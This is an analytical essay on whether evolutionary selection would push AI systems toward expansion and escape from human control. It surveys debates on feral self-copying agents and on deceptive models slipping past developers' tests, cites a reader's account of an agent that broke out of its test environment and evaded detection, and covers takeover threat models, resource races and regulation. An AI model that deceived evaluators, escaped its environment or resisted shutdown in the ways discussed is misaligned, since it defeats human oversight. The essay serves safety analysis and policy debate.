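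The appeal to evolutionary time fits poorly with Ellen's expectation that machines will cause extinction within "decades to centuries". Restraint that lasted 4,000 years would extend far beyond that period. He could fairly reply that generations matter more than years. There are 160 human generations of 25 years each in 4,000 years, and machine parts replaced monthly would go through 160 generations in about 13 years.

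His point about shared needs is stronger, and a detail from the same discussion supports it. A family with too little grazing land can still keep a cow if the cow may wander over other people's land, so the custom helps poor families. The cattle are therefore a good example of beneficial restraint, but a doubtful example of restraint that survives despite a disadvantage. Machines would need a reason to keep people around, or a culture of doing so that lasted without one.

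Finally, Ellen answers that restraint among machines would have to be nearly universal, since even a small part of the machinery that kept expanding could be enough to kill everyone. He says the same about the suggestion that machines could leave the Earth alone and use the rest of the solar system, because some would stay and save the resources needed to leave. Both answers assume that the machines that show restraint do nothing about those that don't. India's cattle don't rely only on individual good will, since many Indian states ban cow slaughter. Enforcement should be easier for a single AI than for a society, because the AI controls the factories that reproduce its parts.

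### The claim that control must fail

Petillo's argument depends most on the fifth of its nine steps, which is that an AI would need more control to preserve its original goals against selection than any system could have. The earlier steps are only that control is imperfect and that some variants favour growth, which a critic can accept without much worry. Participants on both sides call the fifth step the crux, and one concedes in a reply that the conclusion fails if that step is false.

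Petillo says that proving it is beyond the scope of his post, and offers an intuition from physics. Nobody can follow every molecule of a gas, but their motions average out, so its pressure is easy to predict. But when three bodies orbit one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows until predictions of their paths are useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, an AI can't foresee the results of its actions.

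But control doesn't always require foresight. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without any model of how the air moves. Engineers steer spacecraft through a solar system of many bodies by making small course corrections. Chaos can ruin a plan that nobody can revise, but it makes feedback fail only if errors grow faster than the corrections arrive, or if nothing measures them. Ellen knows that control works through feedback, and argues that every stage, from sensing to acting, misses something. He still needs to show that these stages miss enough to matter.

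A commenter objects that people already run complicated systems that rarely fail, and can add backups and safety margins so that small errors cancel out. One reply cites the door panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 Max in flight, even though the company and its regulator had tightened their procedures after two earlier crashes. This is a fair example of how extra controls can miss a problem, but the pilots landed the plane, and the regulator grounded similar aircraft until inspectors had checked them. Petillo suspects that the two sides have different failures in mind. Engineers have become very good at preventing crashes, but have put much less effort into managing the effects of mass air travel on the climate or society, and he is worried about side effects like these.

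Landry's followers sometimes claim more than plausibility. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, Roman Yen's summary of one of Landry's dialogues, describes lasting alignment by external means as strictly impossible. Ellen leaves formal reasoning out of his post to keep it short. A reader who requested a link to the proof of the fifth step was asked to be patient, on the grounds that the argument uses unfamiliar language and readers must grasp its overall shape before a formal version would mean anything to them. That explanation may be sincere, but readers can't check the proof without seeing it. Ellen himself reports that one reader found the claim more asserted than proven.

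In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 183*, Landry connected the problem to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result showing that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has some given property. Rutt took this to mean that nobody can be 100% certain of a complicated program's alignment, and Landry said that the problem went further. The theorem alone doesn't support that further claim. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge rejected a similar inference in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, after popular accounts had read a paper based on Rice's theorem as ruling out complex AI without unintended consequences. Engineers don't have to judge every possible program, because they can choose programs that are simple enough to prove things about. Being unable to guarantee safety also doesn't make disaster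 certain.

So the fifth step is an argument, not a proven limit. A weaker, related claim may be easier to defend. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, written with Westover and Khandelwal, suggests that an AI could become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if its developers select for alignment each time, because their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable. The post's example is an AI given long-term memory so that it can pursue a research topic for months. This hypothesis doesn't require machines that build their own parts, though the post's author doubts that it always holds.

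### How much uncorrected variation it would take

Suppose that a variant part leaves 1 + *s* copies for every copy that an ordinary part leaves, and that checks remove a fraction *d* of the variants in each generation. While ordinary parts hold steady in number, the variant spreads only if

(1 + *s*)(1 − *d*) > 1

If a variant had a 2% advantage, checks that caught 2% of its copies per generation would stop it from spreading. Even if the variant doubled every generation, catching half would be enough. Mediocre checks are therefore sufficient for any variant they can recognise at all, so Landry's conclusion requires variants that the checks almost never catch.

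Such variants could be extremely rare and still matter. Suppose a system had a trillion parts and pieces of code, each replaced once a month. Over 500 years it would make 6 × 10^15 replacements. Most new variants die out by chance while they are still rare, and by a standard approximation one with a 2% advantage has about a 4% chance of establishing itself. The system could then expect one undetected variant to establish itself if one in every 240 trillion replacements produced a heritable, growth-promoting variant that no check could detect. Because such a low rate would be enough, small error rates don't reassure Landry's supporters. Independent safeguards can push failure rates much lower, as the seven copies did for stored bits. But the argument depends on how often undetectable variants would arise, and neither Ellen nor Petillo estimates this.

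One commenter suspects that the argument works only because anything possible happens eventually, and asks whether the predicted outcome would happen before the universe ends. Ellen denies that the argument needs unlimited time, and reports Landry's estimate that extinction would take less than 500 years. In support, he says that machines can reuse existing functions, standard hardware lets code spread quickly, factories make parts in days to months, and conditions on Earth are far from what machines need, so machines would change them more. These are reasons to expect fast evolution, but they don't establish 500 years or any other specific figure.

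At a 2% advantage, a variant that started as one part in a trillion would make up half of the system after about 1,400 generations. That is about 116 years if parts are replaced monthly, and 7,000 years if they are replaced every five years. So 500 years is possible if generations are short and the advantage persists. In the monthly case, the variant would be rarer than one part in a million for the first 58 years, and a controller could easily overlook it. It would then take about 19 years to grow from 1% of the system to half.

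By that stage the controller would have to miss a large increase in the system's use of energy and matter, since the variant matters only because it causes that increase. Expansion might instead come from thousands of different variants, each too rare to attract attention, but it would still be visible in the system's total electricity use. The controller could cap that total without identifying the variants responsible. Selection would continue under the cap and would favour any part that evaded it.

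## The case that AI is bred and not wild

Landry's argument concerns machinery that doesn't need people. Today's AI systems do need them, and people decide which systems to build, copy and release. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that this changes what selection will produce. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but deny that this is enough to predict selfish AIs, because the breeding of dogs and cattle meets the same conditions.

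### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich rely on a later book by Godfrey-Smith, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He imagines a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are features of an evolving population, such as how accurately its members copy themselves and how far their success depends on their own traits rather than luck. Paradigm cases have many small inherited variations, accurate but imperfect copying, and traits that can improve by gradual steps. Marginal cases lack some of these features. An empire, for example, can grow at its neighbours' expense without having distinct offspring.

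AI development differs from the paradigm in several ways:

| Feature | Paradigm case in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Often deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes a whole new design |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors' products |
| What selects | An environment without aims | People with aims |

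Natural selection can still act on lineages that mix. Bacteria, for example, swap genes all the time and still evolve resistance to antibiotics. The two philosophers' claim that selection "loses traction" as innovations spread between lineages therefore offers little reassurance.

Their case depends mainly on the last row. Plant breeders sometimes irradiate seeds to cause random mutations, but the breeders' preferences still determine which plants multiply.

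### Who controls reproduction

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich apply the same test to AI. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI easily meets the standard, because developers decide what to build next. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and letting them compete. Even when developers use evolutionary algorithms, they choose when to start, stop or change the process.

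Domestication can reverse the usual effect of selection on selfishness. In the wild, getting food and staying alive help almost any animal reproduce. But a dog that bites people may have no puppies, because its owners kill it or stop it from breeding. Many breeds have therefore become meek and obedient. The two philosophers accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he first shows that AI meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which breeding also meets, and then predicts the selfishness typical of blind selection.

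The accusation is only partly fair, because Hendrycks also predicts that competition will gradually take the choice away from people. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition between airlines has made flying safer, since passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators punish carelessness. They admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has so many uses that engineers can't list the main ways it fails, as they can for a nuclear reactor.

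They also say that domesticated AIs aren't necessarily safe. An army that bred AIs to kill would control their reproduction completely, just as breeders of fighting dogs do with their animals.

Their largest concession is about feral AI. If AIs copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for processor time and money over many generations, the two philosophers would expect some to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They think this could seriously endanger human societies, and don't rule out that an accident or a reckless person could start the process.

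AIs might also escape human control without undergoing blind selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that highly intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution rather than submit to a "bumbling" process. This is a good reason to doubt that blind selection would shape them, but it isn't much comfort to people, because the AIs would do the breeding by their own criteria.

### What machine learning selects

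Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reaches a similar conclusion from the way developers build AI. An animal's genes persist only if the animals carrying them live long enough to reproduce. He argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and researchers keep the architectures and procedures that produce useful systems. Nothing in this process rewards a system for its own survival.

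An AI also does not need to survive to contribute to later systems. A dead animal passes on nothing more, but each partly trained version of a network is the starting point for the next. A company can start dozens of models for one task and shut them all down afterwards. In "fleet learning", many copies of a system share what each has learned, so the knowledge outlasts any individual copy.

Drexler accepts that AIs can still behave as if they wanted to survive, because they learn from text by people who want to survive and because developers can build systems that pursue goals for long periods. He calls this "contingent agency", since it depends on design choices that developers can change. He worries more about AIs that succeed at pleasing people, as social media feeds do when their operators optimise them for engagement, because selection by people would then do harm even while working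 as intended.

Leaving survival out of the training objective doesn't settle which traits persist. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* examines which patterns of thought inside a model gain influence through selection in both training and deployment. In its example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for a score from another model. If cheating passed the tests and earned a good score, training would reinforce it along with honest skill. Cheating could then spread to later models even if nobody kept the first one running.

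Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is uneven. In his view, those who expect capable AI to be dangerous must show that it always is, whereas he needs to show only that some safe designs exist. This counts against the claim that intelligence by itself produces a drive to survive. It doesn't answer an argument from selection, because someone making that argument can accept that safe designs exist and still predict that other designs will outnumber them.

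### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry anticipated this kind of reply and criticised the comparison with breeding in their paper on evolvable AI. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes their objections and answers them in turn. He then condensed his answers into a letter, which PNAS published in July 2026 with the three researchers' reply.

One of their objections is that nobody controls the reproduction of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Anyone can copy or modify these models, so users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. The researchers say this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, just as thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan. He adds that if breeders want different things, their AIs are less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

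Diversity among breeders makes AIs less likely to converge on traits that breeders disagree about, but every breeder may favour an AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy. Having more breeders also makes it more likely that one will be careless. If 10,000 people each had an independent one-in-10,000 chance per year of releasing a self-copying agent, the chance of at least one release in a year would be about 63%.

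Breeders can also select for traits they never intended. *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* quotes Darwin's distinction between "methodical" selection, which aims to change a breed, and "unconscious" selection, in which people simply keep the animals they prize most. According to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* (2026), Darwin also found that natural selection inevitably continued in human-made environments. A hobbyist who starts twenty agents in the evening and copies whichever are still running in the morning is selecting for agents that keep running, whether or not he wants that trait.

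The researchers also object that later users can undo a developer's work. A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and attackers may select for offensive capability. Boudry says that these users are breeders too, and compares them to tobacco companies that design cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that the harm begins with human intentions, which suggests regulating the people responsible. But breeding by attackers could also prepare an AI to survive without them, because skill at breaking into computers would help it if it ever became feral.

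### Breeding for intelligence

Müller's group also fears that AI developers, unlike farmers who breed sheep for wool, will erode their own control by selecting for cognitive ability. Boudry answers that programmers have improved chess computers for decades, and that these computers now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to switch off. He argues that a desire for dominance has to come from either deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

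Chess programs are a poor test of the objection because they can't mislead their developers in the ways an AI could if it understood how they test it. In their joint paper, Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program as having no idea what it is or how people trained it. They also say many people expect developers to build AIs that do know these things, because such systems would be more powerful.

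Still, selection for intelligence might make an AI better at escaping without making it more likely to try, and breeders could select for docility at the same time. This becomes harder if docility makes an AI less useful, and in their reply Müller and colleagues mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability. An agent that asks permission before every purchase, for instance, is easier to control than one that doesn't, but it saves its owner less time. Customers who chose the more convenient agent would also be selecting for less control.

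### Judging AIs by their behaviour

The researchers argue that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare disasters. This doesn't persuade Boudry, who says in *What Does AI Want?* that people bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genetics. He doesn't claim that this was free of risk, and his paper with Friederich mentions that potato breeders often produced poisonous plants by accident, when a dormant gene became active again.

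Breeding without understanding works best when mistakes appear early and stay local. A farmer who grows a poisonous potato can stop planting it. But if a company gives the same model to a hundred million people in a week, a rare fault can cause harm in many places before anyone traces it.

Unlike a potato, an AI might also produce misleading evidence about itself. Müller's group says researchers already see deceptive abilities and hidden triggers that persist through ordinary safety training. Boudry thinks this is mostly story-telling, because a language model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write. He adds that deception helps animals survive or reproduce, whereas a language model has no such stake. The two philosophers also think the argument is circular, since an AI would already have to be selfish to have any selfishness to hide.

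Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives an AI leverage over people whether the deception evolved or came from training. This avoids the circularity, because selection only has to preserve deception once it exists, not produce the first deceptive AI.

A model's future probably also depends on deception in some cases. Developers choose between candidate models partly by testing them, so a model that gives false but reassuring answers might be released instead of an honest one. The model need not intend to deceive, just as a moth does not intend the misleading pattern on its wings.

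Boudry answers that companies retrain models when they find deception, which makes deception unfit. But that applies only to deception they find. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models are deceptive, and a test catches 80 of them and rejects no honest ones. The deceptive share falls from 10% to about 2%. But if the descendants of the 20 missed models inherit whatever fooled the test, running it again will catch none of them, and the developer will need a different test.

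Nobody has yet shown the whole process Boudry asks for, in which deceptive AIs outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on their deceptiveness. The numbers above show only how testing could allow it.

### Who sets the test in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides discuss the experimental system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025). It is based on the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI conceived by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites its own code when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the 2025 system uses tests instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write and repair software. In each round it picks parents from the archive and has them modify their own code, then tests the new agents, adds the promising ones to the archive and discards the others. Because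 the archive keeps a variety of agents and not only the current best, the system can return to a line that looked unpromising but later turns out well.

Müller's group says that techniques like this one are "edging closer" to an ecosystem without human control, because the agents get better at coding and therefore at modifying themselves. Boudry points out that people chose the two tests, SWE-bench (a set of bugs to fix) and Polyglot (a set of coding problems). An agent's scores on these tests largely determine whether it has descendants.

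The design supports Boudry's classification because, according to *Darwin Godel Machine*, the agents can't change how the system maintains the archive or selects parents. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* likewise calls the experimental evolution of simulated robots a model of artificial selection, not natural selection.

Later systems give agents more freedom. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two others, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. These agents have more control over variation, but they remain domesticated as long as people decide which versions to copy. They would be much closer to feral if they could also rewrite the tests or copy themselves outside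 the experiment.

Even complete control over the test doesn't guarantee that breeders get what they want. If agents scored higher by using more processor time, and the test didn't penalise them for it, selection would favour agents that used more electricity. The breeders could easily fix this by subtracting the cost of the electricity from the score.

### Computer viruses as a precedent

Boudry thinks feral AIs will probably appear at some point, either by accident or because somebody releases them on purpose. He expects them to cause an arms race rather than the end of the world, and his main evidence is the history of computer viruses. A new virus may have an advantage for a while, and some viruses even alter their own code to avoid detection. But defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected, and nothing truly catastrophic has happened in decades. He expects domesticated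 AIs to help hunt down feral ones in the same way.

The history of computer viruses is good evidence that software doesn't take over the world merely because it can copy itself, but it is weaker evidence about evolution. Boudry and Friederich consider most viruses marginal cases of natural selection, because their copies don't vary. People write the improved versions, so this history mainly shows how well defenders do against human programmers.

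An adaptive agent could revise its methods during an outbreak. Suppose each escaped copy makes an average of 0.8 more copies before defenders delete it. The outbreak will die out after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies, including the first. If each of the four new copies has a one-in-1,000 chance of a random change that lets it spread faster than defenders can delete it, there will be about one such change for every 250 escapes. If the agents deliberately look for such changes and each new copy has a one-in-ten chance of finding one, there will be about two such changes for every five escapes. Defenders who can reliably stop ordinary viruses might therefore fail against agents that spread no faster at first.

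In the comments on Boudry's second essay, a reader describes a July 2026 incident in which an agent system running on OpenAI's models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to the reader, the system moved its control channel between public services without human help and used many short-lived environments to avoid detection. This suggests that agents can adapt during an attack in a way that ordinary viruses don't. Such adaptation would count as evolution only if later copies inherited the changes made by earlier ones.

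Boudry also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One reason is that a parasite with only one kind of host dies out when its host does. A feral AI would need computers and electricity, so it would depend on people only while they were needed to run the power stations and replace the chips. He acknowledges that our ancestors were an exception, since they wiped out several species of large animal, but replies that feral AIs would face competition from domesticated ones. That competition would protect people only if the domesticated AIs were at least as capable or had far more computers.

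Another reader suggests that feral AIs would stay fairly docile, just as feral dogs still wag their tails. Some inherited docility would probably last for a while. *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals* reports that feral dogs, cats and pigs are thriving around the world, although biologists often assume that domestication leaves animals badly suited to life in the wild. An AI could likewise keep some of its trained habits and still spread.

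### When to impose controls

The two sides differ more about how close the danger is than about what to do. Müller and colleagues argue that regulators shouldn't wait until the danger is obvious. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. But he too would ban the release of self-replicating agents.

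Such a ban needs a definition of what it covers. Rana and Singh propose checking an AI system, along with the tools and software around it, for five properties:

- it can copy itself or start new instances
- its prompts, memories, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions
- it has ways to vary, such as rewriting itself or merging with other models
- something selects among the versions, for example benchmarks, market performance or success at evading controls
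- it can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services or robots

The proposed rules would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent, as breeders keep pedigrees, covering changes to prompts, memories, tools and merged models. They would absolutely prohibit an agent from acquiring cloud computing by itself or deploying itself without supervision. Developers would also have to be able to revoke each version and test in advance that it still shuts down in unfamiliar conditions.

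A system with the five properties can evolve, but it has not necessarily gone feral. The Darwin Gödel Machine has inheritance, variation and selection, so it would attract attention even though people set its tests. So would many commercial agents that keep memories and compete for customers. A regulator who imposed the strictest controls on all of these systems would burden a lot of ordinary software, but waiting until a system had all five properties might mean acting too late.

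Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds but give no numbers. One candidate is the average number of unauthorised copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone deletes it. The population grows if this number is above one. The virus example shows why a regulator would want to keep it well below one. At 0.8 an escape produces five copies on average, but at 0.99 it produces a hundred, and each new copy is another chance for the agent to improve. Regulators could estimate the number by releasing test agents inside a closed network, though agents might spread more easily on the open internet, where some computers are unmonitored.

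## The case that an AI could forgo resources and keep its place

Boudry and Müller's group both want to stop AIs from reproducing without supervision. If that fails and capable AIs compete with nobody breeding them, whether an AI that holds back loses its place to one that doesn't will depend a great deal on what it gives up, because only some kinds of restraint create a disadvantage that compounds. The simplest version of the selection argument implies that an AI will lose its place whatever kind of restraint it shows.

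### Growth, spending and a single planet

An AI could forgo growth by putting less of its energy and matter into building more of itself. It could forgo final consumption, which is the use of resources for things it values for their own sake, such as beauty, knowledge or happy people. Or it could leave one stock of resources alone, such as the Earth.

In the long run, a restrained AI falls furthest behind if its restraint slows its growth. Suppose it starts at the same size as a rival that doubles every year, but grows 5% more slowly. In a century, it doubles 95 times while the rival doubles 100 times, which leaves it at 2^−5 of the rival's size, or about 3%. If it had instead given up 5% of its resources once and then grown at the rival's rate, it would still have 95% as much as the rival after 100 years, or after 1,000.

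More generally, if growth is slower by a fraction *f* and the rival doubles *n* times,

relative size = 2^(−*fn*)

So the number of doublings matters as much as the handicap, and in the Solar System energy would run out long before the hundredth doubling. People now use about 20 terawatts (million million watts) of power, and the Sun gives off roughly 20 million million times as much. An economy that started at our level would need only 44 doublings to use all of the Sun's output.

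| Growth slower by | Relative size after 44 doublings | Relative size after 100 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% | 93% |
| 1% | 74% | 50% |
| 5% | 22% | 3% |
| 20% | 0.2% | one millionth |

An AI that grew 5% more slowly than its rival would lose most of the Solar System to it but would still be a substantial power when the Sun's output ran out.

If any AI can claim the resources freed when machines wear out, the slower type's share will keep shrinking, but if each AI can hold what it has, the shares will stay the same.

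An AI that continually spends energy on what it ultimately values, such as happy people, grows more slowly because that energy doesn't build factories. If it postpones this consumption, it can grow as fast as an AI that wants only growth, but it gets none of what it wants until it stops saving.

An AI that leaves the Earth alone gives up those resources only once, because there is only one Earth. An AI might instead pass on a rule that every new colony must leave 5% of its own resources untouched. If a colony's offspring are proportional to the resources it uses, this rule cuts the lineage's offspring by 5% in every generation, and after 20 generations the lineage is about 36% as large as one without the rule. A rule to spare only planets that already have life would reduce growth far less if such planets are rare.

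### A race that rewards speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled a race in which colonists who save any resources for purposes other than expansion fall behind. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases", mainly stars, where each surviving seed grows into a colony that later launches its own seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists vary in what they want, that the process continues for a long time, and that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed star, so the first to arrive gets it.

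If one in 100 seeds survives the journey, a colony that waits until it can build 1,000 seeds founds ten new colonies on average. A more impatient type that launches once it can build 100 founds only one. The impatient type multiplies less but reaches each new star sooner, and at the front of the wave, arriving sooner matters more. As long as colonies there can more than replace themselves, some variant can launch earlier with fewer seeds and get ahead.

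The trade stops when no surplus is left. Hanson looks for the strategy with the highest average speed (the distance covered in each generation divided by its duration) among those in which at least one seed per colony survives on average. At the maximum, that average is exactly one. Colonies at the leading edge grow enormously but lose nearly all of that growth in transit.

Tough seeds are also very valuable in the model. A million seeds that can penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources per seed to make them that tough. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* describes the underlying idea more simply: colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or decide not to replicate become outnumbered.

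Hanson's model is less bleak than the paper's title suggests, because it predicts large regions of unused resources behind the frontier. Few colonists stay there, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether competitive pressure might apply only at the borders of each region, leaving the interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted it would stay untouched for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to see.

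Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which gives selection plenty of time. If seeds could cross very long distances, there would be few generations and competition might favour different strategies. Under the earlier formula, a type that starts at 1% of the population with a 2% advantage per generation reaches only 2.6% after 50 generations.

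### Expanding first and spending later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman answered Hanson with a thought experiment about two neighbouring civilisations: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill the universe with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts, who want only to expand as quickly as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at nearly full speed to the most distant galaxies they could reach and only then start making people happy.

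The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry instructions about what to do at the end. But any probe already needs an AI, star maps and a vast technical library, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might add one part in a billion to its data and slow it by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which would matter less than meteorites and the uneven spacing of stars.

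A civilisation that expands slightly more slowly than its rival can avoid being overtaken if the difference is small enough, because the expansion of the universe puts everything beyond about 16 billion light years out of reach. If the two start a distance *d* apart and one is slower by a fraction *f*, the faster probes get round the slower ones after travelling roughly *d*/*f*. If they start 10 light years apart and the handicap is one part in a trillion, the slower one would be overtaken only after 10 trillion light years, far beyond that limit. With a handicap of 1%, it would be overtaken after only 1,000 light years, well inside our galaxy.

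The argument therefore works if waiting to spend is the only difference between the two. It also allows the Eudaimonians to burn some resources. They would use up a star to go faster if the extra speed won them more than one star's worth of new territory, and would stop as the universe filled up and less was left to win. Hanson accepted that patient colonists could do this if they first competed as aggressively as everyone else, but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

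Self-control might be easier to build into a probe than to find in a person. Two other requirements are harder to meet. The probe's goals must survive billions of years of copying, which error correction makes plausible for stored data. Colonies must also be able to protect what they have claimed, or they will have to use the resources they saved to make weapons.

### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano generalised the idea beyond space travel. He considers an AI whose goals conflict with ours and that is trying to gain influence over the long-run future. The assumption is that a similarly sized group of people, helped by their own AIs, could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning money, machines and other resources useful for many purposes.

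The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from game theory. In some symmetrical board games an extra move can never hurt, so the second player can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Applied to AI, the idea is that nobody should lose a competition for resources merely because of what they plan to do with them. If people and the AIs that served them held 99% of the world's resources and a hostile AI held the rest, the people and their AIs could act as 99 separate players, each as large as the hostile AI, and expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

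Much of Christiano's essay lists ways this could fail, beginning with the possibility that people can't get capable AIs to do what they want. People are also physically fragile, so a hostile AI could threaten to release a pathogen, and people couldn't make the same threat against a machine. In the discussion below the essay, he added that some people might hand their resources to a badly aligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

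He also considered that many people care less than an AI might about the distant future, and thought this would give the AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai replied that a one-time advantage could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value. The arithmetic supports both points. If people used 90% of their resources for the present and then invested the rest as well as any AI, their resources would grow as fast as the AI's from then on, but would remain a tenth of what they could have been.

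Dai also objected that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that they wouldn't have to understand it, because the AI acting for them would know everything its competitors knew about which resources are useful. This answer is reasonable if the AI is trustworthy, but people would be relying on judgements they couldn't check.

Copying can also fail when fighting might ruin both sides. Suppose two equally armed AIs, A and B, can each attack once. An attack has a 60% chance of winning everything for the attacker and a 40% chance of destroying both. If neither attacks, each has an even chance of winning. B cares only about its own victory, which it values at 3. A also values its own victory at 3, but values a victory by B at 2, because B's world would still contain some things A likes. Both value destruction at 0.

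A moves first. If it waits, B will attack, because B prefers a 60% chance of winning to a 50% chance. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while attacking is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2. A surrenders because it has more to fear from destruction than B does, even though it has the same weapons and could have used them in the same way.

### Rivals that want only to grow

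In *Can goodness compete?*, a talk from July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for cases in which good values are a handicap even when AIs do exactly what their owners want. He separates the values that direct work from whoever does the work. A parent who can't fight can still keep a child safe by hiring a security guard. Similarly, if capable AIs worked on behalf of human values, those values might remain competitive even after human workers could no longer compete.

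Carlsmith then distinguishes races that both sides would rather avoid from conflicts with rivals that value the waste itself. Two AIs that want resources for making different things would both prefer not to burn half of them in a race, so they have a reason to make a deal. An AI with "locust-like" values has no such reason, because it only wants to consume resources as fast as possible and might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster.

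Shulman's Eudaimonians would have more trouble matching this than making up for a slightly heavier probe. They would copy the Locusts whenever the extra speed gained them more resources than it burned, but beyond that point copying them would defeat the purpose of winning. How much they would lose depends on physics that nobody knows well, especially how much speed burning a galaxy could add and how easy it is to defend a star.

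Some people are confident that defenders have the advantage in space because attackers have to cross enormous distances, but Carlsmith isn't. One commenter on the talk puts the chance that defenders have the advantage at perhaps 80%, and so expects that letting locust-like AIs compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's value. If defenders do have the advantage, a restrained AI needs to be fast only until it has claimed its territory; otherwise, it has to keep matching the weapons of a rival that loves building them.

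Other values could be handicaps too. An AI that refused to lie would lose some opportunities to one that was willing to, and an AI that protected people would have to guard something fragile. Carlsmith also mentions AIs that save effort by not caring whether their successors share their values. The commenter adds that in a race to launch probes, anyone who wanted to think carefully first could fall behind. If a rival doubled in size every year, an AI that spent ten years reflecting instead of growing would end up about a thousandth of the rival's size.

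Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to choose an imaginary rival because it has the advantage. Real competition might never produce a pure locust, and there is no single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land. He still thinks competition gradually favors AIs that are more like locusts, because an AI that values power for its own sake may gain a small advantage over one that values it only as a means. A small advantage is enough for selection if it lasts long enough, though the limits on the number of doublings and generations apply here too.

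### Agreements and a single dominant power

If rival AIs would all prefer a slower race, an agreement can let each of them give up the same share of its growth, such as 5%, without falling behind the others. Hanson (2008) likewise says that whether our descendants treat their surroundings greedily or gently depends on how strongly they coordinate. In biology, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but there is little coordination at larger scales.

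The agreement has to cover anyone who could grow large enough to matter. Suppose one AI secretly breaks it, starting with a millionth of the others' combined resources and doubling every year relative to them. It would take about ten years to reach a thousandth of their resources and another ten to match them. If inspectors detect the cheat when it reaches a thousandth, the others have about ten years to stop a much weaker opponent. If inspectors don't detect it until it reaches a quarter, the others have two years. If the cheat doubled every month instead, they would have about ten months in the first case and two in the second.

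The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a stronger remedy in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He feared that competition could eliminate much of what makes life worth living, for instance by favouring minds that had cut out every activity that didn't help them compete, perhaps including consciousness. He argued that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, could reliably prevent this. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a powerful AI or a set of global rules with effective enforcement.

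A singleton could tax fast-growing types instead of banning them. In the example of the AI that grows 5% more slowly, the rival's holdings double each year, while the restrained AI's multiply by about 1.93. An annual tax of 3.4% on the rival's holdings would cancel the difference. Evolution would then act only on the ability to avoid the tax.

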